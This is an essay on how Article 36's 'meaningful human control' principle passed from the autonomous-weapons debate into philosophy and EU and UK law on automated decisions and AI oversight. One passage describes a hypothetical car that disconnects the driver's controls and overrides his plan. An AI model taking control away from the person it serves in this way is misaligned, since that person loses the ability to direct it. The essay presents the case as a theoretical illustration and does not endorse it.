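# The influence of Richard Moyes's "meaningful human control" on AI ethics and governance

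## Where the phrase came from and why it could leave the weapons debate, 2013–2016

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people substantively control what a machine does, rather than just being present or pressing a button. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which use sensors and software to determine exactly where and when to apply force after a person activates them. Writers on AI ethics and governance have since applied the phrase to systems unrelated to war.

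Richard Moyes worked in landmine clearance and bomb disposal before he turned to weapons policy and law. He leads Article 36, a British organisation named after the article of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to review the legality of new weapons. In 2016, Moyes credited the organisation, not himself, with coining "meaningful human control". The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, had also credited Article 36 in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014).

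### The demand of 2013

In March 2013 a British defence minister assured the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems "will always be under human control". The Ministry of Defence's doctrine, from 2011, was looser. It described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without seeking human approval, as "only a small technical step", and said this would be legal provided the system properly assessed the rules of war.

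Article 36's policy paper *Killer Robots* (April 2013) responded to both statements. The organisation objected that a promise of "human control" excludes almost nothing, since somebody always sets some parameters of even a fully autonomous weapon's mission. It asked the government to make a narrower commitment to meaningful human control over individual attacks. The operator and the planners would need adequate information about the target area, the system's reasons for suggesting a particular object as a target, and the weapon's likely effects. A person would have to start the attack by a positive action. Those who weighed the information and carried out the attack would have to be accountable for what happened.

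Seven months later Article 36 took the demand to Geneva, to a meeting of the states that belong to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which governments went on to discuss the subject. Its memo for the delegates, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), explained why armed forces could not meet the demand simply by keeping a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve a system's action before it takes effect. That person might press a "fire button" every time a light came on, with no other information, which would leave every decision of substance to the machine.

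By 2016 Moyes had reduced the case to two premises. First, people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. Second, a human who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not exercising control in any substantive sense. So some control is necessary, and it has to reach a threshold, which Moyes called "meaningful". The argument doesn't establish where that threshold lies. It also starts from a claim about what people accept, with no deeper moral theory behind it, which suits diplomacy better than philosophy. Article 36 had written in the 2013 memo that no state was likely to argue for releasing weapons that roamed at will and killed without reporting back to anyone.

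### Why "meaningful" stayed undefined

Diplomats objected that the word "meaningful" was vague. In *Key elements of meaningful human control*, a background paper he prepared for Article 36 in April 2016, Moyes replied that the vagueness was deliberate. He wrote that the organisation had always offered the phrase as a way to structure a debate, not as its conclusion. At the Geneva meeting in November 2013, Article 36 (2013) had asked states to consider how to define the phrase, partly so that they would not spend their time on hypothetical scenarios.

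Moyes also argued that a different adjective would not help. "Appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" and "necessary" would each be as vague as "meaningful" until somebody specified which elements of control a person needs. A 2012 United States directive already required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Moyes mildly preferred "meaningful" because he thought it was general and suggested human meaning rather than something technical or bureaucratic, whereas "appropriate" tied the standard to particular contexts and "effective" tied it to outcomes. He also suspected that some of the complaints came from officials who disliked a formula that no government had proposed.

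UNIDIR's researchers had been more even-handed about it. They called "meaningful" inherently subjective, and observed that some people would think human control required a person to approve each attack, while others would think good design and reliable functioning provided it. They also doubted that the concept needed a precise definition, since the law of war prohibits "unnecessary suffering" without defining it. As a practical reason for caution about strict definitions, UNIDIR cited the analyst Paul Scharre's point that large numbers of uncontroversial weapons already in use would fail one set of minimum standards raised at the Geneva talks in May 2014.

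Because the phrase was left open, others used it less precisely than Article 36, which had specified control over individual attacks. At the same November meeting, Human Rights Watch (2013) called for meaningful human control over "targeting and kill decisions". By 2014, UNIDIR found that people were using the phrase without specifying what humans should control, so listeners could take it to mean control over weapon systems, their critical functions or attacks.

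### The four elements of control

Moyes tried to give the phrase content in two papers for the Geneva talks of April 2016. One was his own background paper. He wrote the other, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes 2016), with Heather Roff, a researcher in politics and international relations at Oxford and Arizona State University. Both papers set out the same four elements in nearly the same words.

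Both lists begin with predictable, reliable and transparent technology. A predictable system responds in the ways its users expect. A reliable one seldom fails, and its failures are not catastrophic. A transparent one works in a way that practical users can understand, and Roff and Moyes wanted operators to be able to interrogate it about the goals and reasoning behind its actions. None of these requirements appeared in the April 2013 list, which covered information, action and accountability. Adding them put part of the burden on designers and manufacturers, who may have finished their work years before anyone uses the product.

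The user also needs accurate information about the outcome sought (including the outcomes to avoid), the technology, and the context in which it will operate. This information may come from many people and systems, but it has to come together so that someone can make an informed judgement. Moyes treated control as a means of turning a commander's intent into results. On that view, predictability is less a property of the machine alone than of the machine in a particular place.

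Another element is timely human judgement and action, with a potential for timely intervention. Someone has to start the process while the information is still accurate, and someone may need to be able to stop a system that runs for long. Roff and Moyes allowed that "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days. For systems that work faster than people can, they accepted intervention by "another system, process, or human". This was a considerable concession, because when another machine intervenes, any control people have at that moment is what they built in beforehand.

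The last element is accountability. People should know in advance that they will face consequences for what they do or fail to do with the system, and the organisations that produce and maintain it should answer for their part. This is meant to prevent what philosophers call a responsibility gap, where a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. Roff and Moyes called it the "accountability gap", a term they took from a 2015 report by Human Rights Watch. They thought that much of the difficulty arose from treating weapons as agents. If a weapon is a tool, the person who controls it is responsible for it, and the existing law on commanders, who answer for subordinates under their "effective control", offers a model. Roff had elsewhere compared advanced autonomous weapons to the marine mammals that navies use to locate mines. A handler who fails to train such an animal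 properly is guilty of dereliction of duty. But this solution works only as far as the control is real. Naming an operator as responsible does not close the gap if that operator could not have understood what the system would do.

Moyes did not claim that the four elements settled how much control is enough. He wrote that they are cumulative and that each has its own test of sufficiency. The papers do not define those tests, which Roff and Moyes expected governments to set by political choice.

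### Why the unit is an attack

Article 36 asked for control over attacks because the law of war already sets duties for each attack. Additional Protocol I requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify the objective, choose the means, and cancel or suspend the attack in certain circumstances. Moyes read these as duties on human beings. A machine can run a process that resembles a legal rule, such as firing only at heat patterns typical of armoured vehicles, but it is the commander who applies the law, by anticipating what that process will do. An object is also a lawful target only if attacking it offers a military advantage in the circumstances at the time, so a person has to judge this afresh for each attack. A machine therefore may not proceed from one attack to another on its own, or set its own objective. Even a weapon that told soldiers from civilians without error would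 need someone to judge each attack.

The size of an attack is not fixed in law, and one attack may include several strikes on several objects. Moyes gave the example of a group of fighting vehicles. If they are within a bounded area that the commander knows about, it may be reasonable to let a weapon strike each of them. As the group spreads over more ground, the commander understands less of what surrounds each vehicle, and the law sets no point at which that understanding becomes inadequate. Moyes feared that autonomy would expand the meaning of "attack" until a commander could approve a whole operation as a single attack, based on its broad expected results, even though individual strikes within it broke the law. He wanted the requirement of meaningful human control to counter this by moving commanders towards judgements about specific events over short periods and small areas.

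Sensor-fused munitions, which Article 36 had described in the 2013 memo, illustrate the point about area and time. A commander positions the search area shortly before launch, and the weapon strikes the first object there that matches its settings. If it is set to detect engine heat, that object might be an armoured vehicle, a tractor or a school bus. When the area is small and the search is brief, the commander can know what else is there. A larger area contains more that the commander does not know about, and during a longer search people and vehicles come and go and the commander's intentions may change. The weapon's effects become harder to predict, which reduces the commander's control. Moyes added that the comparison holds only between environments of equal complexity, since a large area of sea may be easier to understand than a smaller area of land.

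### What could leave the weapons debate

The weapons debate has not yet produced a treaty. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), the Geneva talks of November 2026 ended in a compromise that gives countries two years to suggest regulations, binding or optional. The phrase had begun to reach a wider audience more than a decade earlier. In early 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter on AI that drew more than 4,000 signatories, including specialists in the field. Article 36's *Need for meaningful human control over weapons highlighted by AI experts* reported that the research priorities attached to the letter included working out what meaningful human control over weapons should look like and how engineers could maintain it as systems developed. This brought the phrase to AI researchers, though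 still in connection with weapons.

The same institute then funded the paper by Roff and Moyes, which was worded more generally. They began with how people might understand human control over technological processes "in general terms", set out the four elements as conditions for control over "technology", and only then applied them to the use of force. They used "machine" to include software systems and artificial agents as well as robots. The four elements do not require a weapon, and with very little change they could apply to a hospital's diagnostic software or a bank's system for approving loans. Although Roff and Moyes had stated the elements generally, they did not extend them to such uses, and Roff complained in 2024 that others had misread the phrase.

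The disarmament writers also had some contact with the philosophy of technology. In a passage on how designers might build human control into weapons, they used the term "value sensitive design", which means taking moral values into account when designing a technology. They cited a 2007 paper by Jeroen van den Hoven, the Dutch philosopher who co-wrote a general theory of meaningful human control in 2018. The citation is only one endnote, so it is slight evidence. It shows that they drew on van den Hoven's field before he published that theory, but not that he took anything from them.

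The point about the fire button also applies outside weapons, to any official who approves a computer's recommendation without understanding it. The reasoning about area and duration applies too, because any system that runs for longer, and over more ground, than its user can follow will be harder to predict. The attack is harder to replace, because it gave Article 36 a unit that the law already recognised and over which a particular person already had to exercise judgement. A refused loan might be a rough equivalent, but a system that ranks or filters material continuously has no natural stopping point, so anyone who applies the phrase to it has to say what people are supposed to control.

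In a note to the 2013 memo, Article 36 said its concern was with weapons and not with "civilian applications of this technology". Moyes touched on civilian uses ten years later, in evidence to the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He said in passing that society had already accepted that automated decisions in civilian life needed new rules because existing law did not fully cover them. He offered this as a parallel to support new rules for weapons, and did not propose meaningful human control as the standard for loans or welfare payments. When a peer later asked how to write rules that would outlast the technology, Moyes advised against naming particular forms of AI or computer configurations. He said rules should specify what the human user needs to be able to understand and do.

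## The philosophical theory of 2018: when a system counts as under human control

Moyes left it to governments to decide how much control is enough. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, took the principle from Article 36, citing its 2014 and 2015 papers. But they objected that policy-makers and designers "lack a detailed theory" of what it means, and so cannot derive laws or design guidelines from it. They cited Roff and Moyes among those who had already noticed the problem.

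Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven observed that people had used the phrase "meaningful human control" almost exclusively in discussions about banning autonomous weapons. They proposed extending it to robotics and AI in general, arguing that transport accidents, healthcare and the abuse of personal data can affect people's lives as much as military operations do.

### Guidance control

They started from compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for what they do even if their actions have ordinary, possibly deterministic, causes. This suited their purpose because it does not make responsibility depend on a special human power to escape causation. If responsibility did depend on such a power, handing any decision to a machine might seem to end human responsibility for it.

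They chose the compatibilists John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who had argued in 1998 that a person is morally responsible for an act when they have "guidance control" over it, meaning that the act comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and is the person's own. A process responds to reasons if, in a broad enough range of circumstances, it would lead the person to recognise a strong reason to act or refrain, and to follow it. An agoraphobic fails this test if they know they ought to help somebody in trouble in the street but cannot leave the house. The process is the person's own if they have taken responsibility for it, which involves seeing that their decisions affect the world and that other people may fairly react to them for those decisions. Brainwashing and subliminal persuasion rule this out, but tossing a coin does not, because a person who knowingly settles an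 important matter that way is still responsible for the decision.

Fischer and Ravizza wrote about a single human mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven counted the machine as part of the decision process, drawing on philosophers who think that the mind extends into the tools a person uses. This let them ask whether the whole arrangement of people, software and surroundings responds to reasons, and whether it is anyone's own. The rest of their argument depends on this step, but they spent little more than a paragraph on it.

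### The tracking condition

To make responsiveness more exact, they turned to Robert Nozick's 1981 theory of knowledge, which tried to explain why a true and justified belief can still fall short of knowledge. Suppose someone watching a Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal goes to make coffee, returns to see Federer win match point, and switches off the television. In fact, rain had interrupted play and the broadcaster was showing the previous year's final, which Federer also won. Later that day, Federer wins the real match. The viewer's belief that Federer won is justified, but it is true only by luck.

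For Nozick, a person S knows a proposition P only if four things hold:

- P is true.
- S believes P.
- If P were false, S would not believe it.
- If P were true, S would believe it.

The viewer fails the third condition, since they would have believed that Federer won even if he had lost. The last two conditions concern what a person would believe if circumstances were different. A belief that meets them "tracks" the truth, as the mercury in a thermometer tracks the temperature.

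Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied this test to machines as the tracking condition, which has two parts. A system must track the relevant facts, so that if the world were different it would detect the difference. It must also track the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, so that if those reasons were different it would behave differently. They wanted systems to meet this condition "demonstrably and verifiably", however many layers of software separate a person from the result.

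They illustrated a failure with a classifier, described by Ribeiro and colleagues in 2016, that distinguished photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It sorted new pictures correctly, but it relied on snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and the huskies did not. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A long run of correct results is therefore weak evidence of control, and checking for tracking requires varying the circumstances.

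A system that works by probabilities can meet the condition, and somebody has to set a threshold of reliability for each purpose. The reasons must be human, but they may belong to designers, programmers or legislators rather than the operator. An automated car, for example, should follow all the rules of the road and some of the unwritten conventions, though perhaps not one driver's eccentric reading of them. Designers can also meet the condition by changing the surroundings. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if it drives in a separate lane without them.

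### The tracing condition

Responding to reasons is not enough, since a brainwashed person also responds to somebody's reasons. The tracing condition corresponds to Fischer and Ravizza's demand that the process be the agent's own. Its model is the drunk driver, who is in no state to control anything at the moment of the crash. We still hold the driver responsible because the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving. If somebody had secretly drugged the driver's tea, the responsibility would trace back to that person.

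Responsibility for what a machine does may trace back to several people. Airliners carry systems that steer them away from a collision, and pilots normally defer to these in a split-second emergency. Van den Hoven had argued in 1998 that pilots ought to check beforehand that the equipment will allow them to do their duty, and that those who neglect this are responsible if it later prevents them from doing so. But pilots depend on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, who may be responsible if the fault is theirs. Designers therefore have a duty to give users a system that users can check.

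Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition of tracing, at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and its possible effects. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

In one example, the engineers of a partly automated car know that it sometimes fails to recognise an obstacle, and that people are bad at watching a machine that usually works. They do not feel responsible for accidents, because the driver has accepted terms and conditions that make the driver responsible. The driver does feel responsible, but overestimates what the car can handle. No one person both understands the risks and feels responsible, so when the car crashes there is a responsibility gap. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*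 (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) describes a similar case. The 2018 version involved programmers and military commanders.

The example also shows that the definition leaves unclear whether people must actually be aware of their responsibility. Engineers who do not feel responsible might still be "in a position to understand" that others will blame them, and then the condition is met and there is no gap. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss their own case as though actual awareness were necessary. This stricter reading fits their purpose better, since they wanted tracing to ensure that there are people able and motivated to prevent accidents, as well as somebody to blame afterwards. That purpose explains why they recommended training and licensing for drivers alongside new rules on liability.

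### What the theory loosened and what it tightened

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accepted that a system can be under meaningful human control while no operator is doing anything. Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, had insisted that a person take a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven replied that control in the morally relevant sense does not require anyone to be close to the event in space or time. They did not think this excused existing weapons, because a robot that started attacks without supervision in an unstructured environment would fail the tracking condition. It could not follow the reasoning that the law of war requires.

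The other consequence is that a system can be under control while it serves bad ends. They imagined a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. The weapon responds to the commander's reasons, even though they are wrong, and the commander understands both the weapon and their own responsibility. The attack is therefore under meaningful human control despite being a crime. They concluded that control is necessary but not sufficient for a good system.

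Moyes requires timely human judgement over each attack, whereas the 2018 theory is less strict about who must exercise control and when. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, a later paper, observes that accounts written for weapons typically place control with a designated operator, such as a commander. Under the 2018 theory, a legislator or programmer may exercise control instead, and nobody has to make a new judgement for each attack or any comparable unit. The two views are closer than they look, though, because Moyes also accepted, within limits, weapons that strike after their commander has finished acting.

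The theory is stricter than Moyes's account in other respects. Moyes asked for predictable technology, but a predictable machine can still fail to respond to a morally important change in its surroundings. The tracking condition requires the machine to respond to such changes, or its designers to keep it where such changes do not occur. Moyes also listed information and accountability as separate elements, while tracing requires one person to have both the understanding and the sense of responsibility.

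The theory does not supply the threshold that Moyes left out. It replaces the problem of defining "meaningful" with the problem of defining "relevant". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conceded that people who agree on the tracking condition may still disagree about whether a given system meets it, because they disagree about which norms the system should follow.

### Near and distant reasons

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio placed the reasons on a scale according to how closely they influence what a system does. Near reasons, such as the intention to brake or steer right, are simple and usually close in time to the action. Plans, such as getting home safely, are further along, and the laws and values of a society are at the far end. The scale combines a model from traffic psychology, which divides driving into operating, manoeuvring and planning, with philosophical work on intention. They also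 treated tracking and tracing, which the 2018 paper had presented as conditions, as criteria that a system can meet to varying degrees.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio used the scale to discuss a fatal accident in 2016, in which a Tesla on "autopilot" drove into a lorry that was crossing the road. Tesla argued that the driver should have been watching. If only near reasons mattered, the car was under control, because it would have stopped if the driver had braked. But the driver also wanted to arrive alive, and the car responded badly to that reason because its sensors missed the lorry and it could not detect that the driver was in no position to intervene. If it had detected this, it might have slowed down and pulled over earlier. They concluded that more human intervention does not always bring more meaningful human control, and that better automation may increase control if the car responds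 to the reasons that matter.

To show how an engineer might use the scale, they wrote a simple algorithm with two rules:

- Respond to a near reason if and only if it does not conflict with a more distant one.
- Respond to the nearest reason that the first rule allows.

They then imagined John, who is tired and wants to drive past the scene of an accident. His car disconnects the steering wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to go and help, because the legal duty to assist victims is a more distant reason than his plan to get home. They added that they were not necessarily advocating such cars, and that other rules could give drivers more freedom. The car counts as under human control because it obeys the legislature, even though John cannot control it, which shows how much the idea had changed since the Geneva discussions.

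They also considered the objection that no machine could recognise reasons and conflicts between them. They answered that the people and infrastructure around the machine can do much of the recognising. The objection looks weaker now that AI models with both image and text input can interpret a scene and discuss it. *CARE Drive* (2026) offers a framework for evaluating whether such models respond to reasons in automated driving.

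### Which reasons count

A driver's intentions and plans may be mistaken, which raises the question of whether a system should follow them. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) distinguished two senses of "reason". A motivating reason is what moves somebody to act. For example, Alida takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain and does not want to get wet. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If it is not going to rain, Alida has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but not a normative one. Veluwenkamp found that earlier writers, including Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, had explained tracking in terms of motivating reasons, such as intentions and plans.

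He argued that this was an error, given where the theory came from. A drug addict acts on motivating reasons but cannot act on the good reasons for stopping, so Fischer and Ravizza would deny that the addict has guidance control. If the 2018 theory draws its authority from theirs, its "reasons" must also be normative reasons. On that reading, the weapon of a commander who knowingly launches an unlawful attack would fail the tracking condition, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven said it met. The weapon responds to what moves the commander, but not to the facts that count against the attack.

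Veluwenkamp then raised a further problem. On many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, normative reasons are the same for everybody. If preventing a crash would do the most good, that is a reason for the driver, the designer and the regulator alike. A car that responds to it tracks no one person's reasons in particular, so tracking cannot reveal who is responsible. He saw three ways out:

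- Deny that such shared reasons exist, which means rejecting a widely held family of moral theories.
- Go back to motivating reasons, and find some other philosophical support for the theory.
- Give up the idea that tracking helps to assign responsibility, and leave that to tracing alone.

He thought the last of these was the most plausible. It is probably the cleanest solution, but it changes the theory considerably. Tracking becomes a standard for how a machine ought to behave, and only tracing connects the machine to a particular human being. The revisions are still in use. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) applies both the scale of reasons and the argument about normative reasons to AI agents.

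### Four properties for designers

This theory does not specify what an engineer should build. In *Meaningful human control* (2021), Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, a Delft group that included van den Hoven, proposed four properties that a system should have. The group brainstormed across disciplines and grouped the results, so the properties are informed suggestions and do not follow strictly from tracking and tracing. The group applied them to an automated car and to a hiring system that scores recorded video interviews by applicants' facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice.

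The system should have an explicit "moral operational design domain" and stay within it. Car engineers already specify the roads and weather in which an automated car can operate. The group's domain also covers what the system ought to do. For example, a person can use a hammer as a weapon, but should not. For the hiring system, the domain might include the employer's wish to reduce discrimination and the applicants' interest in deciding how they present themselves.

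The people and the AI should also have compatible representations of the task and of each other. If a driver believes the car is steering while its software leaves the steering to the driver, the car may crash. In hiring, the employer and the applicant need to mean the same thing by "teamwork" or "creativity", and the software needs to use the same definition.

The group adopted a rule from earlier work on human-machine systems that people's responsibility should match what they can do, which can be written as ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility. A manager who has the final say over hiring but signs off the software's recommendations without assessing any candidates has authority without the ability to use it.

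Finally, there should be explicit links between what the AI does and the decisions of people who know they are responsible. Whoever makes a morally important decision about the system should be aware of it at the time, and after any outcome an investigator should be able to find the decisions that led to it, so somebody has to log them. The group acknowledged that this may be more demanding than the 2018 tracing condition, which required only that a person with the right understanding exist.

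Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues considered each of the four properties necessary, but did not think that all four together were sufficient. Each property is a matter of degree, so designers have to work out case by case how much of it is enough.

### Testing the theory on drivers

Few researchers have checked whether people experience this kind of control. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 drivers in a simulator with a virtual-reality headset and had them overtake slower traffic on a country road. The car controlled its own speed, and the drivers shared the steering with an automated system. In every automated trial, the system failed without warning and steered towards a motorcyclist, so the driver had to prevent a collision.

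Each driver tried two arrangements four times each. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation push on the steering wheel at the same time. In traded control, the automation gives way completely once the driver pushes hard enough, and takes over again after the driver relaxes. After each trial, the drivers rated statements from 1 to 10. Five statements were based on the design properties and covered, for example, whether the drivers had sufficient control, whether the car understood their intentions and whether they felt responsible. The researchers compared the ratings with measurements of what the drivers did.

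Under shared control the drivers reacted faster to the failures, intervened more often, used less force and kept a larger margin before a collision. Exploratory comparisons suggested that they also felt more in control. The researchers predicted 15 relationships between the drivers' feelings and their behaviour but confirmed only one: the more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. Contrary to another prediction, drivers who reacted more slowly reported more control. With 24 participants, mostly from a university, the study may have been too small to detect the other relationships, and George and colleagues present it mainly as a demonstration of a method.

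The results still give reason to be cautious about questionnaires. The automation followed a prerecorded path and never adapted to the drivers, so any driver who felt understood was mistaken. Drivers rated their responsibility highly under both arrangements, but the researchers had told them beforehand that they were responsible. That half of the tracing condition seems fairly easy to produce by instruction. The other half, an accurate understanding of what the car can do, is harder to produce, and drivers' ratings of their own understanding cannot show that they have it.

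## Human control in policy and law on automated decisions, 2018–2026

Van den Hoven brought the principle into European policy in the same year he published the philosophical theory. He was rapporteur for *Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and 'Autonomous' Systems* (2018), a statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, an independent body that advises the European Commission.

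### A documented borrowing

The group wrote that in debates on autonomous weapons and vehicles there seemed to be "a broad consensus that Meaningful Human Control is essential for moral responsibility". It explained that the principle was first suggested for weapons, and cited Article 36 in a footnote. The group overstated the consensus on vehicles, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had observed that same year that people used the phrase almost exclusively about weapons.

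For decisions about people, the group called for "meaningful human intervention and participation" rather than control. It argued that human dignity requires this in matters that concern human beings, and that it is wrong to manage people in the way we manage objects or data. Intervention is a weaker demand than control, since a person can intervene in a process that they don't otherwise direct. Participation, though, could include the people whom a decision affects, who had no such role in Moyes's account because it was about commanders.

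The statement ends with nine principles, none of which names meaningful human control. The closest is autonomy, which requires that people be able to choose whether, when and how to delegate decisions to machines, and that the machines be transparent and predictable enough for users to intervene or stop them. Moyes also lists transparency, predictability and intervention, but the group did not attribute this passage to anyone.

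The omission mattered because later drafters worked from the principles. Three days after the statement appeared, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a news item from van den Hoven's university, TU Delft, called the statement the cornerstone of the EU's planned guidelines on AI ethics. The expert group that wrote those guidelines in 2019 built on the nine principles, and the first requirement on its own list was "human agency and oversight".

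### Data protection law has its own root

An automated decision is one that software makes about a person, wholly or largely by itself. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, says that areas such as social benefits, medical diagnoses, recruitment and credit approvals increasingly rely on such decisions.

European law restricted automated decisions long before the term "meaningful human control" was used. A French statute of 1978 barred decisions based only on an automated profile of someone's personality. The EU's 1995 data protection directive gave everyone the right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluates personal aspects such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work.

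Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced that rule in May 2018. It covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

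The word "solely" left a gap, because an organisation could avoid the rule by having somebody approve every result. Europe's data protection authorities addressed this in guidelines finalised in February 2018, which require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The person who carries it out must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Otherwise the decision still counts as solely automated.

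This is nearly the same as Article 36's objection to the soldier who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on. The authorities could have borrowed from the phrase "meaningful human control", which was more than four years old by then, but no evidence supports this. The guidelines do not cite Article 36 or discuss weapons, and the authorities had a sufficient reason of their own to want a word like "meaningful". Article 22 itself cannot have been borrowed from the phrase, because its main idea dates from 1995.

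In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. A bank therefore cannot be sure of avoiding Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee make the final decision.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in British law

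The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone who applies this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision is reached by profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers may specify by regulation cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement. Roff and Moyes had expected governments to make a similar political choice in setting the threshold for meaningful human control of weapons.

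The Act puts the word "meaningful" into statute but uses it differently from Article 36, which considers weapons without meaningful human control unacceptable. In Britain, an organisation may make most significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, provided that it informs the people affected, lets them make representations and contest the decision, and gives them access to human intervention. Stricter limits apply when the decision relies on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A lack of meaningful involvement therefore triggers safeguards but is usually lawful. The wording most probably comes from the data protection guidance, and there is no evidence that Parliament took it from Article 36.

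In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the wider legal framework "patchy and confused" and objected that companies developing AI are far too free to pass liability on to the organisations that use it. Those organisations can then pass the blame to the employee who signs off the decision. In 2018, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies had asked whether people would become "moral 'crumple zones'", inserted into automated systems just to absorb liability.

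### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires human oversight whether or not a decision is solely automated. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for recruitment and for assessing people's creditworthiness. The provider has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to:

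- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and watch for malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

A separate article of the Act requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators have postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit.

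Article 14 resembles Moyes's four elements more closely than the data protection rules do, because it places duties on designers and requires information and the ability to intervene. The resemblance doesn't show that its drafters used his list, since engineers and safety regulators had their own reasons for wanting informed operators and stop buttons. His work could have influenced the Act indirectly, as the Act's preamble refers to the 2019 guidelines, which built on the 2018 statement, which cited his organisation, Article 36. The statement probably contributed something to the EU's general commitment to human oversight, but the evidence doesn't support a claim that the Act borrowed the phrase "meaningful human control" or the four elements.

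### Four minutes for each refusal

Suppose a bank's software recommends refusing 120 loans in a day, and one employee signs off every refusal. In an eight-hour day without breaks, the employee has four minutes for each file. HIIG, a Berlin institute for research on the internet and society, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. If 12 of the 120 files are ambiguous and take 20 minutes each, they take up half the day, leaving about two minutes and 13 seconds for each of the other 108.

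None of the three laws sets a minimum time, so a four-minute review is neither lawful nor unlawful in itself. Under the GDPR, a regulator would ask whether the employee sees the application or only the score, whether they can reverse a refusal on their own authority, and whether they ever do. If the employee has no real influence, the refusals are solely automated. The bank then needs one of the permitted grounds and has to offer applicants a way to contest the result, which would need to include a better review than the first.

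The questions in Britain would be much the same, with particular attention to how far the refusals depend on profiling. Failing the test would have milder consequences, because the bank could keep refusing loans this way as long as it provided the safeguards.

Under the AI Act, an inspector would start earlier, with the software, and examine whether its maker had told the bank where it tends to go wrong and whether the screen helps the employee notice when it does. The inspector would then look at the employee's training, authority and workload. The four minutes would matter more directly here, as evidence of whether anyone could oversee the system effectively at that pace.

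If the employee never reverses a refusal, the software may be very good, or the employee may have stopped reading the files. The bank could find out which by adding files with known errors to the queue and counting how many the employee catches. Checking the tracking condition requires the same kind of test.

### Whether reviewers correct machines

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green examined this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 such policies and compared them with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. The policies therefore give governments a reason to adopt faulty software, and make it easier to blame the staff who use it. Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show that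 its planned oversight works. His survey predates the AI Act and today's AI models, but the policies he criticised relied on human oversight, as the Act does.

The European Commission's research centre has since run a large experiment on recruitment and lending. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues started with 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany, who played applicants. As a stand-in for performance at work, each applicant spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. Each also received a loan of 100 units, which an imaginary project turned into 300, and decided how much to repay. On average they repaid 108 units.

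The researchers used these results to train two kinds of AI for each scenario. The "generic" AI used an applicant's gender and nationality, along with age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI did not receive gender or nationality, which made it less accurate. In the lending scenario, its accuracy was 84.5%, against 91.7% for the generic version. The researchers did not check either figure on a separate set of applicants.

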